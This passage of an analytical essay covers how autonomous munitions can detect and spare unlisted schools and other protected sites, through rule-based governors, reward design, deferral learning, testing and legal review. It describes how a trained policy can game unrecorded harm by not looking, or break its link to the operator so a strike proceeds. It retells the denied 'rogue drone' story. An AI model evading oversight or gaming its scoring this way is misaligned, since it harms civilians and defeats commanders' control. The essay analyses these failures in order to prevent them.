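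An approval should also expire. If the operator studied a picture of an empty yard and the reply arrives 24 seconds later, the children may have come out. The munition should check that the scene still matches the picture the operator saw, and that the approval includes the coordinates of the object it is about to hit. Checking the coordinates guards against what happened at Kunduz, where the crew asked the right question but received an answer about a different building.

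## Building and training the response

Engineers can turn a directive like that into software by writing fixed rules, which a reviewer can read line by line. They can also train the response, in which case nobody writes the behaviour down and it depends on the training examples and how the system's attempts are scored.

### The ethical governor

The best-known set of fixed rules is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at Georgia Tech built with US Army funding in the late 2000s. It is named after the governor that regulated the speed of James Watt's steam engine. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the software that controls the robot's weapons, and it can block the proposed attack.

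It works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings, map data and orders into plain statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It loads the active rules. Prohibitions from the law of war are in long-term memory, and changing them requires special two-key permission. Rules of engagement for the particular mission are in short-term memory.
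3. It checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
4. It checks the obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If none applies, it also blocks the attack, so a target that is merely lawful is not enough.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least other damage.
6. It compares that damage with a table. A target at the bottom of a five-point scale of importance justifies no collateral damage, while one at the top justifies even "high" damage.
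7. It releases the weapon or blocks the attack. If it blocks the attack, it also reports which rule was responsible.

Arkin's group tried the governor on a simulated drone with missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, a convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that left both buildings undamaged but might kill the people in the taxi, which the table allowed. The group invented the table's values for the demonstration. In a real weapon, whoever filled in the table would make the proportionality judgement in advance, as with Zając's price tags.

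For an unlisted school, the first step matters most. A rule against striking near a school applies only if another part of the software has produced the statement "the target is near a school". Arkin's group called accurate recognition a major assumption of their work. If the building is marked "warehouse" on the map and the camera software has no category for children, no prohibition applies, and the governor permits the strike without any error in its logic.

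An engineer could improve this by reversing the rule, from "block if a protected object is near" to "block unless the software has inspected everything within 60 metres and found no protected object". Missing information would then stop the strike, which fits the duty to verify much better. The munition would also abort more often in fog, or beside any building its sensors can't see into.

### A weapon that can only refuse

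Galliott and Scholz consider the governor too ambitious. Their weapon can only refuse a strike, and it needs just a short, hard-coded list of reasons to refuse. They argue that a more complex machine morality could introduce fatal errors in more ways, especially where interests conflict.

| What the software must work out | Ethical governor | Galliott and Scholz's weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the target is lawful | Yes | No |
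| Whether orders require the attack | Yes | No |
| Whether something protected is nearby | Yes | Yes |
| Whether headquarters already knew about it | Only if someone adds a rule | Yes |
| How much harm the attack would do | Yes | No |
| Whether that harm is acceptable | Yes, from a table | No |

In the fourth row, the weapon refuses only if the protected object is unexpected, so it needs a record of what headquarters expected. Suppose planners approved a strike near a hospital, and the munition detects a red cross 40 metres from the hospital's recorded position. The cross may mark the same hospital, recorded with a slightly wrong coordinate, or a clinic that opened last week. The record should therefore include outlines and pictures of the protected objects the planners considered, and the weapon should refuse if it can't match what it detects to one of them.

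The list of reasons to refuse also needs more entries, because a new school has neither a protective symbol nor a known position. In the opening flight, the weapon would refuse only if someone had added children, or simply people, to the list.

Part of the idea has become a product, although it advises soldiers instead of restraining a weapon. Bradley (2021), in *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets*, describes software from the Australian company Cyborg Dynamics that grew out of a paper by Scholz. It labels people and places in an image and warns the soldier which must not be attacked. The developers wrote the legal and ethical framework before any code, and they check the output of one neural network against another. This check helps only when the two networks make different mistakes, and Bradley gives no error rates.

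### Hiding behind protected signs

If a weapon reliably refuses to strike near a red cross, an enemy has a reason to paint one on a rocket launcher.

Galliott and Scholz reply that such deception is illegal and may even help the attacker. A red cross is conspicuous by design, so surveillance aircraft can look for new ones and staff can ask the Red Cross whether each is genuine. Once headquarters knows that a sign is false, the sign is no longer unexpected, and the weapon won't refuse the next order. They also argue that a target that tries to damage or blind the weapon in self-defence isn't behaving like a humanitarian object, so the weapon doesn't need to refuse.

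The reply about false signs works fairly well for buildings, because a false sign saves the target only once. Headquarters can then check the sign and send another munition. The reply works badly for a truck, which will have left before the Red Cross responds. The radio emblem that Hinck and colleagues propose would at least be harder to forge than a painted one.

The reply about self-defence is weaker. Hospitals may have armed guards, and a guard who shoots at a munition diving towards a ward may be acting lawfully. A nearby air-defence battery unconnected to the hospital may also jam the munition.

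Neither reply deals with an enemy who parks a real launcher beside a real school. No sign is false, so surveillance has no deception to expose. Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields, but it also provides that a violation by one side does not release the other from its duties to civilians. Just Security makes the same point about misused emblems. The attacker has the same options as in the opening flight, and will sometimes lose the target.

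If hitting a protected entity is twenty times as bad as losing a good shot, refusing to fire is the better policy until false protective signs outnumber genuine ones by more than twenty to one. An enemy could reach that ratio, at least locally, by painting the signs on trucks. Commanders would then need a way to suspend the rule for a particular kind of sign in a particular area. That decision should be theirs, because if the software relaxed the rule by itself after enough false signs, the enemy's deception would remove protection from real ambulances.

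### Written tests and learned estimates

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose a design that combines learned software with written rules. The learned part lists the possible attacks, predicts their results and scores each result for military advantage and civilian harm. It learns to do the scoring from examples that people have labelled. The written part then applies the legal tests. Its test for proportionality is

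harm / advantage ≤ p

where p is the highest acceptable ratio. Kwik and colleagues argue that the legal tests have to be open to inspection, but that the law sets no rigid standard for how a commander arrives at the estimates, so opaque neural networks are acceptable for that part.

They didn't build or test anything. One of their formulas, for the duty to choose the less harmful of two targets that offer a similar advantage, has a mistake that shows why written tests are useful. As printed, it selects the first target if the advantages are similar and the first causes less harm, and otherwise selects the second. Suppose target A scores 10 for advantage and 1 for harm, while target B scores 5 and 8. The advantages aren't similar, so the formula selects whichever target is listed second, even if that is B. A reader can find this error in a few minutes and an engineer can correct it in one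 line, whereas finding the same error inside a neural network might take hundreds of test flights.

Written tests can't correct bad estimates, though. If the learned part misses the school and predicts no harm, the ratio is zero and the attack passes for any value of p. The design also multiplies the harm of each outcome by its probability, so a 5 percent chance of killing 20 children becomes an expected harm of one child, which may well be under the limit for attacking a rocket launcher. A separate rule should therefore stop the attack when a large harm is possible but unconfirmed, and have the munition look again or ask.

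Somebody also has to choose the values that the written part needs, such as p, and the advance control directives that Devitt proposes are a sensible place to record them. A directive would also describe the weapon's capabilities, the terrain and weather covered, the missions authorised, who is responsible for each function and what records the weapon must keep. In flight, the software would compare the situation with the scenarios in the directive and note any differences from the data it was given.

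Devitt also warns that patients' advance care directives have often failed to affect the outcomes that matter, because medical conditions change quickly and few conversations cover enough possibilities. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind and can be restricted to a few functions. This only partly answers the problem, because in war, as in hospitals, it is mostly the situation that changes. A directive should therefore state which situations it covers, and the weapon should abort in any other.

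In medicine, a patient's directive may lose its validity if it rests on misleading information, and Devitt applies similar reasoning to commanders. An officer who approved strikes beside a building labelled a warehouse has not agreed to strikes beside a school, so the software should treat the approval as void if the camera contradicts the label.

### Rewards and limits

Fixed rules leave many smaller choices open, such as which side to view a yard from, how long to circle and whether a question is worth the delay. Reinforcement learning can help with some of these. A program flies thousands of simulated missions and is scored on the results, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

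Suppose a designer gives 10 points for destroying the target and subtracts 100 for recorded harm to a protected object and 1 for asking a human. Protected objects are present in 5 percent of missions.

A policy that always strikes earns 10 points per mission but loses 100 in one mission out of twenty, so it averages 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 points. A second policy looks first and asks in 10 percent of missions, losing 1 point each time it asks. It asks in every mission with a protected object and always spares the object, so it averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.10 × 1 = 9.4 points. Training should therefore favour looking and asking.

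The 100-point penalty puts a price on harm. Constrained reinforcement learning uses a limit instead. Training looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the harm at that step, d is the most harm allowed, and E means the average over many missions. A common method is to maximise

E[Σ rₜ] − λ(E[Σ cₜ] − d)

while adjusting λ, the penalty for each unit of harm. The training process raises λ when harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below.

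Whether this limit is safer than a penalty depends largely on d. Suppose the designer allows one harmed object per hundred missions, so d is 0.01, and removes the 100-point penalty. Always striking harms 0.05 objects per mission, which breaks the limit. But a policy that strikes without looking in one mission out of five, and looks in the other four, harms exactly 0.01. It averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9.4 = 9.52 points, which is better than the 9.4 for always looking. The best policy under the limit therefore uses up the whole allowance. λ is then 12, so the limit has the same effect as a penalty of 12 points per harmed object, much less than the original 100.

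Where the law forbids an attack outright, the designer should set the limit d to zero. Because d limits only the average over simulated missions, the designer should also put a fixed rule between the policy and the weapon to block forbidden attacks.

Research on constrained learning also tends to assume information that is missing here. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, note that some of this research assumes the program has exact information about which actions are unsafe. Other work gives the program a policy known to be safe and resets it from time to time. A munition over an unlisted school has no information that the strike is unsafe, and the damage can't be undone.

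### When harm goes unrecorded

Now suppose the scoring system takes away the 100 points only if the weapon's own detector saw the protected object.

| Policy | Average if all harm is recorded | Average if only harm the detector saw is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Always strike, never look | 5 | 10 |
| Look, ask in 10 percent of missions, spare the object | 9.4 | 9.4 |

The policy that never looks now scores best. It hits a protected object in one mission out of twenty, but none of these hits are recorded. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points wouldn't help, because the policy never incurs it.

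This can happen without the software intending to deceive. During training, it might by chance approach from an angle that leaves the yard out of the image. That mission would score slightly better than the others, so training would make the angle more common.

A careful engineer would avoid this mistake in a simulator, which records every child's location. The mistake is easier to make with records from real strikes, such as the officer's record of a successful attack in the opening flight. A company that trained its next version on such records would be using the right-hand column.

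The record of harm should therefore come from something the policy can't influence. In training, that is the simulator's list of what was present. After real strikes, it could be later satellite images, hospital records and witnesses. These sources can be incomplete. If they record a share q of the harm, a policy that never looks averages 10 − 5q, which falls below 9.4 once q is above 12 percent. This calculation assumes the gaps are random. If investigators rarely reach remote villages, training could produce a policy that looks carefully in cities but not in villages.

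Training the detector separately, then freezing it and fixing when it runs, also helps by preventing the policy from improving its score by detecting less. A designer could also deduct a point for any strike made without inspecting the blast area. That would cut the average score for never looking from 10 to 9, below the 9.4 for looking. The designer would then need to define "inspecting" carefully, or a single blurred frame would be enough to avoid the deduction.

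A well-known story from 2023 seems to show a much more dramatic version of this problem. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, described a simulated drone that had to destroy missile sites, with a human having the final say. According to the society's account, as quoted by Willison (2023), training had "reinforced" destroying the sites as the preferred option, and the drone attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. Later, when training stopped it from attacking people, it destroyed the communications towers instead.

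None of this happened, even in a simulation. An Air Force spokesperson told Navy Times that it was a hypothetical thought experiment (*Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, 2023). Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke", though he still considered the outcome plausible.

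The story is therefore not evidence about any real system. Training will, as the story suggests, favour ways around a refusal if refusals lower the score. But for a policy to learn to attack its operator, the simulator would have to include the operator as something the drone could hit, and the designers would have to forget to penalise it. A policy is more likely to learn to break the link with its operator. Suppose a munition continues whenever a question gets no answer. A policy that flies behind a hill before asking will lose the link, and the strike will go ahead. If the harm also went unrecorded, this would raise the average from 9.4 to 9.9. If the default is to abort, the policy gains nothing by losing the link, which is another argument for that default.

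### Learning when to ask

Engineers can also train the decision to ask. In learning to defer, the software learns from past scenes in which both it and a human gave an answer. Training tries to keep this total low:

loss = (1 − a) × machine's error + a × (human's error + cost of asking)

Here a is 1 if the software asks an operator and 0 if it decides alone. Suppose the software is wrong in 30 percent of foggy scenes, operators are wrong in 10 percent, and asking adds 0.05 to the loss. The loss is then 0.15 for asking and 0.30 for deciding alone, so the software should ask. In clear weather, the software might be wrong 2 percent of the time and operators 1 percent. The loss is then 0.06 for asking and 0.02 for deciding alone, so the software should decide alone.

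In thick smoke, the software might be wrong 40 percent of the time and operators 45 percent. Under the formula, the software should again decide alone, although nobody should trust its answer or the operators'. The designer has to count a wrong strike as much worse than a needless abort, so that the software aborts when it decides alone in smoke.

The training examples also have to match real conditions. If the human answers come from rested volunteers with a sharp picture and plenty of time, the software will request human input too often and give it too much weight.

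Learning to defer works best in scenes like those in the examples. Plaut and colleagues study the harder case of a program that starts with no knowledge, in a world where some mistakes are permanent. In their example, one of two unknown actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the program can't find out which is which without risking disaster. They let the program ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do, when a situation is unlike anything it has met. Otherwise, it relies on what it learned in similar situations.

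They prove that, under certain assumptions, the average gap between the program's results and the mentor's shrinks towards zero, as does the share of steps on which the program asks for help. This holds even if the program never sees the same situation twice. They believe it is the first such guarantee for a world with infinitely many situations and no way to undo mistakes.

The result supports asking in unfamiliar situations, but it would be hard to apply to the munition, partly because the guarantee weakens quickly as more features are needed to describe a situation. With n features, the guaranteed limit on total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), so halving the limit on average shortfall takes 2 to the power (2n + 2) times as many steps. That is 64 times as many for two features and about four million times as many for ten. A camera image has far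 more than ten features, so engineers would first have to compress it into a few that matter.

Measuring similarity is an even bigger problem. The proof assumes that knowledge of one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity decreases. If the program measures similarity by roof shape and size, it will treat a school in a converted warehouse as familiar and won't ask for help. It needs a measure that gives more weight to twenty small figures in the yard than to the whole roof.

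A munition that explodes can't use the result of its attack to improve, and the ICRC wants to prohibit weapons that keep learning after activation. The program would therefore have to learn mostly in simulation, where it could ask experienced officers for help as its mentors. The resulting policy would be at most about as good as those officers, since the guarantee compares the program with its mentor, not with a perfect decision-maker.

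### Protected objects absent from training

No set of training examples will include every kind of protected object. Suppose a munition trained to spare hospitals and schools encounters a monastery sheltering refugees. The detector may have no category for monasteries. Or it may detect the people correctly, but the policy may strike anyway because training never penalized it for hitting a monastery. Better cameras can help only with detection.

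Even basic categories such as protective emblems and humanitarian logos appear to be absent from the training data for military targeting software, or to count as background noise, according to Just Security. The article also notes that aid workers, like soldiers, travel in convoys, use armoured vehicles and communicate a great deal. So software trained mainly on military targets could mistake an aid convoy for a military one. The US Defense Department has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers.

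Some evidence on whether restraint carries over comes from language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in several ways. When they trained one model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task from the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

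The last finding is the most worrying for weapons, because a manufacturer who trains a munition on a thousand simulated schools and tests it on another hundred may get an excellent score and still learn little about how it would behave near a monastery. The encouraging results are harder to apply here because they come from large models that learn from written explanations, while a small network that learns to steer a munition from images and points has no such explanations. The nearest equivalent would be much more varied training. Engineers could include camps, markets, funerals, buses and buildings of no recognisable type, and deduct points for harm to anyone who isn't part of the target, regardless of how the building is labelled.

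A large language model could also direct several munitions from a ground station. It might apply the reasons for sparing a hospital to a monastery without any training on monasteries. But it would depend on what the munitions sent, and a message such as "warehouse, 20 warm objects" would give it very little to reason about. It would also need a radio link and would have to reply within the same few seconds that a human operator has.

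Until someone shows that restraint carries over to actual weapons, designers can limit the damage by letting the learned software stop a strike but never start one or overrule a fixed prohibition. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher who criticised the ethical governor for being unable to learn, suggested a similar limit. Musandu would accept unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns without labelled examples, only for inspecting or restraining attacks. But the proposal also includes a rule that contradicts this limit by letting a weapon learn from observation that a target is hostile and attack it.

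Under a one-way arrangement, if the learned part generalizes poorly, the monastery gets no more protection than the fixed rules provide. The weapon may also abort needlessly, perhaps often over a town unlike any in the training data. If an officer switches off the learned part because of these aborts, the weapon should record who did so and when.

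## Testing whether the response works

Before an officer relies on a munition to spare an unlisted school, someone has to show four things:

1. The munition notices protected entities that are missing from its target data.
2. It then responds as its directive specifies, by aborting, circling or asking.
3. It responds before the last abort point.
4. It still strikes when nothing is wrong, often enough that its users leave the function switched on.

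A munition that aborted every strike would look perfect on the first three, so testers can't skip the fourth.

These claims are still too loose to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists vague, inconsistent and untestable requirements among the difficulties of testing autonomous systems. A testable version of the first claim might be that the munition fails to detect fewer than 1 percent of groups of ten or more people within 60 metres of the target, over towns, by day and in clear weather. This version doesn't cover night or fog, so nobody should use the munition over a town in those conditions until it has been tested in them.

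Even a precise claim needs an argument that the test results apply to real use. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and concluded that this argument is the weak point in testing AI agents. A system can pass every required test without giving anyone good grounds to expect the same behaviour in the field. They think testers can support narrow claims about these systems but not broad ones. Their review leaves out simpler software, probably including a munition's fixed detector, but such a detector has a similar problem. Three hundred test flights without an error over a desert range are weak evidence of how it will perform over a town in snow.

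### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that states consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and can approve it with conditions.

Buchan's example is an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when driving slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at speed, on rough ground or in bad weather. The reviewers can turn those results into a checklist for commanders. To write such a checklist for the munition, they need to know in which conditions it performs poorly, which an average over all conditions doesn't show.

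More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 states are known to conduct these reviews, according to a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can rarely judge how thorough they were. A state that buys a weapon must also do its own review rather than rely on the maker's or another government's.

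Software that learns from data is harder to review because developers often can't explain why a neural network gets the right answer. Buchan warns that a good test record may then be "more luck than judgement". Luck is unlikely to explain thousands of varied successes, so the more serious worry is that the network relies on some feature of the test sites that is absent elsewhere, such as the colour of the ground. If developers can't satisfy the reviewers, Buchan suggests limiting the weapon to stable, predictable surroundings or requiring direct human control, and refusing approval if that is not enough.

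Buchan would treat an updated weapon as new, and require another review, only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but turning software that defends a network into software that attacks other networks would. Australia, by contrast, plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

A detector update fits neither of Buchan's examples. The munition's purpose stays the same, but the update may change millions of numbers inside the network, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the network still recognises children at dusk. One workable rule is to repeat a fixed set of tests after every change to the detector or the response, and to order a new legal review if the results differ in a way that affects the conditions of use. Test results can also go out of date without an update. Richard and colleagues recommend setting expiry conditions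 for evidence. For example, results from summer flights might expire at the first snow.

### Designing the tests

The munition's developers shouldn't know what the tests contain. *Department of Defense Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent set of test data that testers never share with developers. The set must share no examples with the development data, and it must include new kinds of examples.

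The testers should keep some kinds of protected object out of this munition's training data and use them only in tests. If developers trained it on schools and hospitals, the tests might include a monastery, a tent camp and a bus station. Once the developers learn which kinds the munition failed on, they will train it on those, so the testers will need new kinds for the next round.

The 2024 manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it would not cover a munition that learned its response through simulated rewards.

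Testers start with simulation because failures there do no real harm. They can run thousands of approaches while varying the weather, the angle, the number of people and the age of the map. When they find a failure, they change one thing at a time to see how far the failure extends. If the munition fails to detect twenty children in a yard in light rain, they might try the same yard with no rain, then with forty children.

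Hardware trials then run the real camera, processor and radio on a bench, with recorded or artificial scenes as input. These trials reveal delays and lost images that a simulator may leave out. Engineers may also have compressed the neural network to fit the munition's processor. According to the manual, evaluators should consider how this affects the network's performance.

**Live flights.** The munition flies without a warhead over a mock town with heated dummies in the yards. A piloted aircraft can test the response to real people by carrying the munition's camera and software along the same approach and turning away at a safe height. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a crash puts no crew at risk. It also warns that technical measures may not match performance in operations, which is a good reason to include flight tests.

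At each stage, the testers introduce faults without telling the developers or the operator. The correct responses below follow the directive suggested earlier for a munition over a town.

| What the testers arrange | What the munition should do |
|---|---|
| A school stands at an aim point that an old map labels a warehouse | Abort |
| Children are 30 metres from the launcher, and the link works | Break off, circle and ask |
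| The link drops after the munition has asked | Keep circling, then abort and fly to the disposal site |
| The operator approves an empty yard, but children come out before the reply arrives | Reject the approval and ask again |
| The operator's approval gives the coordinates of another building | Reject the approval and ask again |
| The operator mistakes the children for soldiers and approves | Possibly strike, which counts as a failure of the whole system |
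| The launcher is alone in a field | Strike |

An operator's mistake matters even if the munition follows its instructions perfectly. If the report covered only the software, a flight with such a mistake would count as a success.

The testers should record:

- how far away the munition was when it first raised an alarm
- whether it chose the specified response, and why
- how many seconds remained before the last abort point
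- what the operator answered, how quickly, and whether the answer was right
- how many sound strikes it aborted
- when users switched the function off, and their reasons.

The reason for each response matters because a munition can turn away by accident. If it lost sight of the launcher just as the children appeared, the flight looks like a success even though the munition may not have detected them. Averages can also mislead, because a munition that responds with eight seconds to spare on average may still respond too late in one flight out of fifty.

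Users are unlikely to switch anything off during a two-day demonstration. To test the fourth claim, a unit would have to train with the munition for several weeks, including days when false alarms spoil one exercise after another.

### How many trials are enough

Even if the munition passes every trial, its true failure rate could be above zero. A simple calculation gives a likely upper limit for that rate.

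If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1 percent. A munition with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every trial. If it fails some trials, the testers need to run more to support the same claim.

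| Failures | Trials needed to show a rate under 1 percent | Trials needed to show a rate under 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

A trial counts towards the sample size for a failure only if that failure could happen in it. A flight with no protected object present can't show whether the munition fails to detect them. If one flight in ten includes a protected object, 3,000 flights provide 300 tests for missed detections and 2,700 for needless aborts.

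The testers could save money by putting children in every scene, but the operator would soon learn to expect them. Putting children in only one scene out of a hundred may be closer to real use, but the testers would then need 30,000 flights to get 300 tests with children. One in ten is a compromise, and it probably still makes operators look more alert than they would be in a war.

**Repeated scenes** provide less evidence than new ones because their results are related. Suppose the testers fly 3,000 approaches over 30 mock schoolyards, 100 over each. If the munition recognises a given yard either every time or never, they have in effect run only 30 trials. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. In practice the results will vary somewhat between approaches to the same yard, so the correct figure lies between these two. Building more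 yards is the cheapest way to improve the test.

The same problem applies to kinds of object. If the munition spares all ten kinds that the testers held back, the exact upper bound on the share of other kinds it would fail to spare is still about 26 percent. Even that bound assumes the testers picked the ten at random from all the kinds the munition might meet, when they more likely picked the ones they thought of.

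Simulated trials have a different weakness. They measure how often the munition fails in the simulator, which may differ from how often it fails in real use. If the simulator wrongly treats window glass as transparent to heat, for example, the munition may detect pupils at their desks whom a real thermal camera would miss. Running more simulated flights would not correct this error.

Testers can check the simulator by flying some of its scenes for real. Suppose 3,000 simulated trials and 100 live ones all succeed. The live flights show that the simulator and reality disagree in at most about 3 percent of cases. The failure rate in simulation could itself be about 0.1 percent, so the real failure rate could be as high as about 3.1 percent. The 100 live flights alone would have given a bound of about 3 percent, so the simulated trials haven't lowered it. An analyst can get a lower figure only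 by making assumptions about how the simulator goes wrong. Simulation is still worth doing because it finds failures before anyone pays for a live flight.

Retesting can also produce a misleading result. A munition that fails in 1 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If its maker runs the series ten times, each time after a software change that doesn't affect the failure rate, the chance of at least one clean series rises to about 40 percent. Testers should therefore report every series they ran and restart the count after each change.

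### Existing benchmarks

The most relevant published test is REBAR, the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated drone that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks what it finds. They ran 215 configurations, varying the direction of approach, how well hidden the targets were, and how many civilians were present and how close they were.

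The drone recognised military objects and civilians well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders, even in configurations that the benchmark rated as easy. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be. Their conditions for marking a target include the detector's confidence, views from several angles and consistent labels across images, none of which concerns bystanders. The drone could apparently detect civilians well, but nothing connected those detections to its decision. Testing the detector alone would have missed this defect, which the munition in the opening flight also had.

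The listed values for the four settings allow only 72 combinations, so many of the 215 configurations were probably close variants of each other. This hardly weakens the finding about bystanders, because a few trials are enough to reveal a serious fault. But it would matter a great deal if someone used 215 successes to claim a low failure rate.

REBAR's scoring also needs care, because a drone's score can rise when it does worse. Each test item has a difficulty, and the score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the items the drone passed. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone passes items with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30. In the next run it fails only the easiest item, and its score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure, the share of items passed, falls from 100 to about 67 percent, but a buyer who saw only the score would think the drone had improved.

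DARPA, which funded this work, also runs ASIMOV, a programme meant to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. DARPA (2024) awarded contracts to seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin and Kitware, a software company whose staff also worked on REBAR. The programme does not build weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Keller describes ASIMOV in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* as a 24-month programme in two phases, so it should be close to finishing if it has kept to schedule.

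Ronald Arkin, who built the ethical governor, is part of another DARPA-funded group. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose simulating many variants of a mission and scoring the weapon on five principles. For the principle of responsibility, a score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it just meets the law, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers mean it exceeds that baseline, and added letters record ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. Their example is the convoy on which Arkin's group tried the governor, but they report no results.

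A lawyer has to define the baseline before anyone can calculate the score, so the method doesn't avoid the dispute about what counts as excessive harm. It could still be useful if it lets the commander see which baseline the lawyer chose.

Some simulations leave out the hardest part, which is recognizing the protected site. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes running a digital copy of an autonomous weapon through generated scenarios to assess its ethical decisions. For simplicity, it assumes that the weapon can already detect and classify targets reliably. That is reasonable for studying how a weapon weighs known facts, but such a simulation can't show whether the weapon would recognize an unlisted school.

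A language model that directed munitions from a ground station would need a different kind of test. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models. In each crisis, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on targets with both military and civilian uses, and five on purely civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

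| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 |

Even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in only about 1.4 percent of its actions, assuming each country took all three of its actions every turn. But over a whole crisis, two out of three simulations included at least one such strike. The average expected harm per strike on civilian or mixed-use targets also rose from 16.5 simulated casualties in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testers should therefore run a model for as long as its users will, because a short trial may end before the worst behaviour starts.

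All three models are now old, so these results are a poor guide to current ones. Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. The menu also labelled the hospital as a hospital, so the experiment tested whether the models would choose to attack a known protected site. The munition must first find out that the site exists.

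### How reliable is reliable enough

No treaty sets an acceptable failure rate, and Directive 3000.09 refers only to "acceptable levels". Critics including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, Human Rights Watch and Sparrow doubt that autonomous weapons can distinguish lawful from unlawful targets reliably enough to be used at all.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon has no single level of reliability, because reliability depends on the task, the place and the user. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine will keep it working better than a novice would. The article gives the example of a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source. If someone fires it where civilian transmitters are operating and it hits one, the missile has behaved predictably and the fault lies with the person who fired it.

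This argument is right about testing, and it supports the narrow claims and conditional approvals described above. It helps less with the unlisted school. Although a marine can clear sand from a rifle, an officer can't steer a munition around a school he doesn't know about. If the munition can't recognise such schools, he should keep it away from towns, so the article and its opponents may nearly agree on this point.

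The article proposes comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. It argues that comparing a machine's reliability directly with a person's is misleading, because people also choose, prepare and launch the machine. This objection applies to a standard many people would accept, that a weapon should make no more mistakes than a human crew.

Wartime records are a poor basis for either comparison. By Hamre's figures, about 0.32 percent of the strikes in Kosovo killed people by mistake. Suppose an unlisted protected object is at risk in one approach in a hundred, and the munition hits every such object it fails to detect. It could fail to detect 32 percent of them and still match the Kosovo rate. If such objects were at risk in only one approach in a thousand, a munition with no detector would have a lower error rate than the crews. The crews also attacked mainly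 targets that planners had studied beforehand, which the munition doesn't do.

A fair comparison would give both groups the same scenes, including the same old maps and broken links. It would also be expensive because it would need many scenes. If ordinary crews hit protected objects in 2 percent of the scenes that contain one and users of the munition do so in 1 percent, the testers would need about 2,300 such scenes per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A trial with 50 scenes per group would probably find no difference, and the maker could then advertise the munition as no worse than a human crew.

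How reliable the detector must be also depends on the decision it is meant to support. Using the earlier values, the detector that catches 90 percent of unlisted protected objects prevents harm equivalent to 180 lost shots in 1,000 approaches. It is therefore worth having if it causes fewer than 180 needless aborts, a false-alarm rate of about 18 percent. Users would probably switch it off at a much lower rate.

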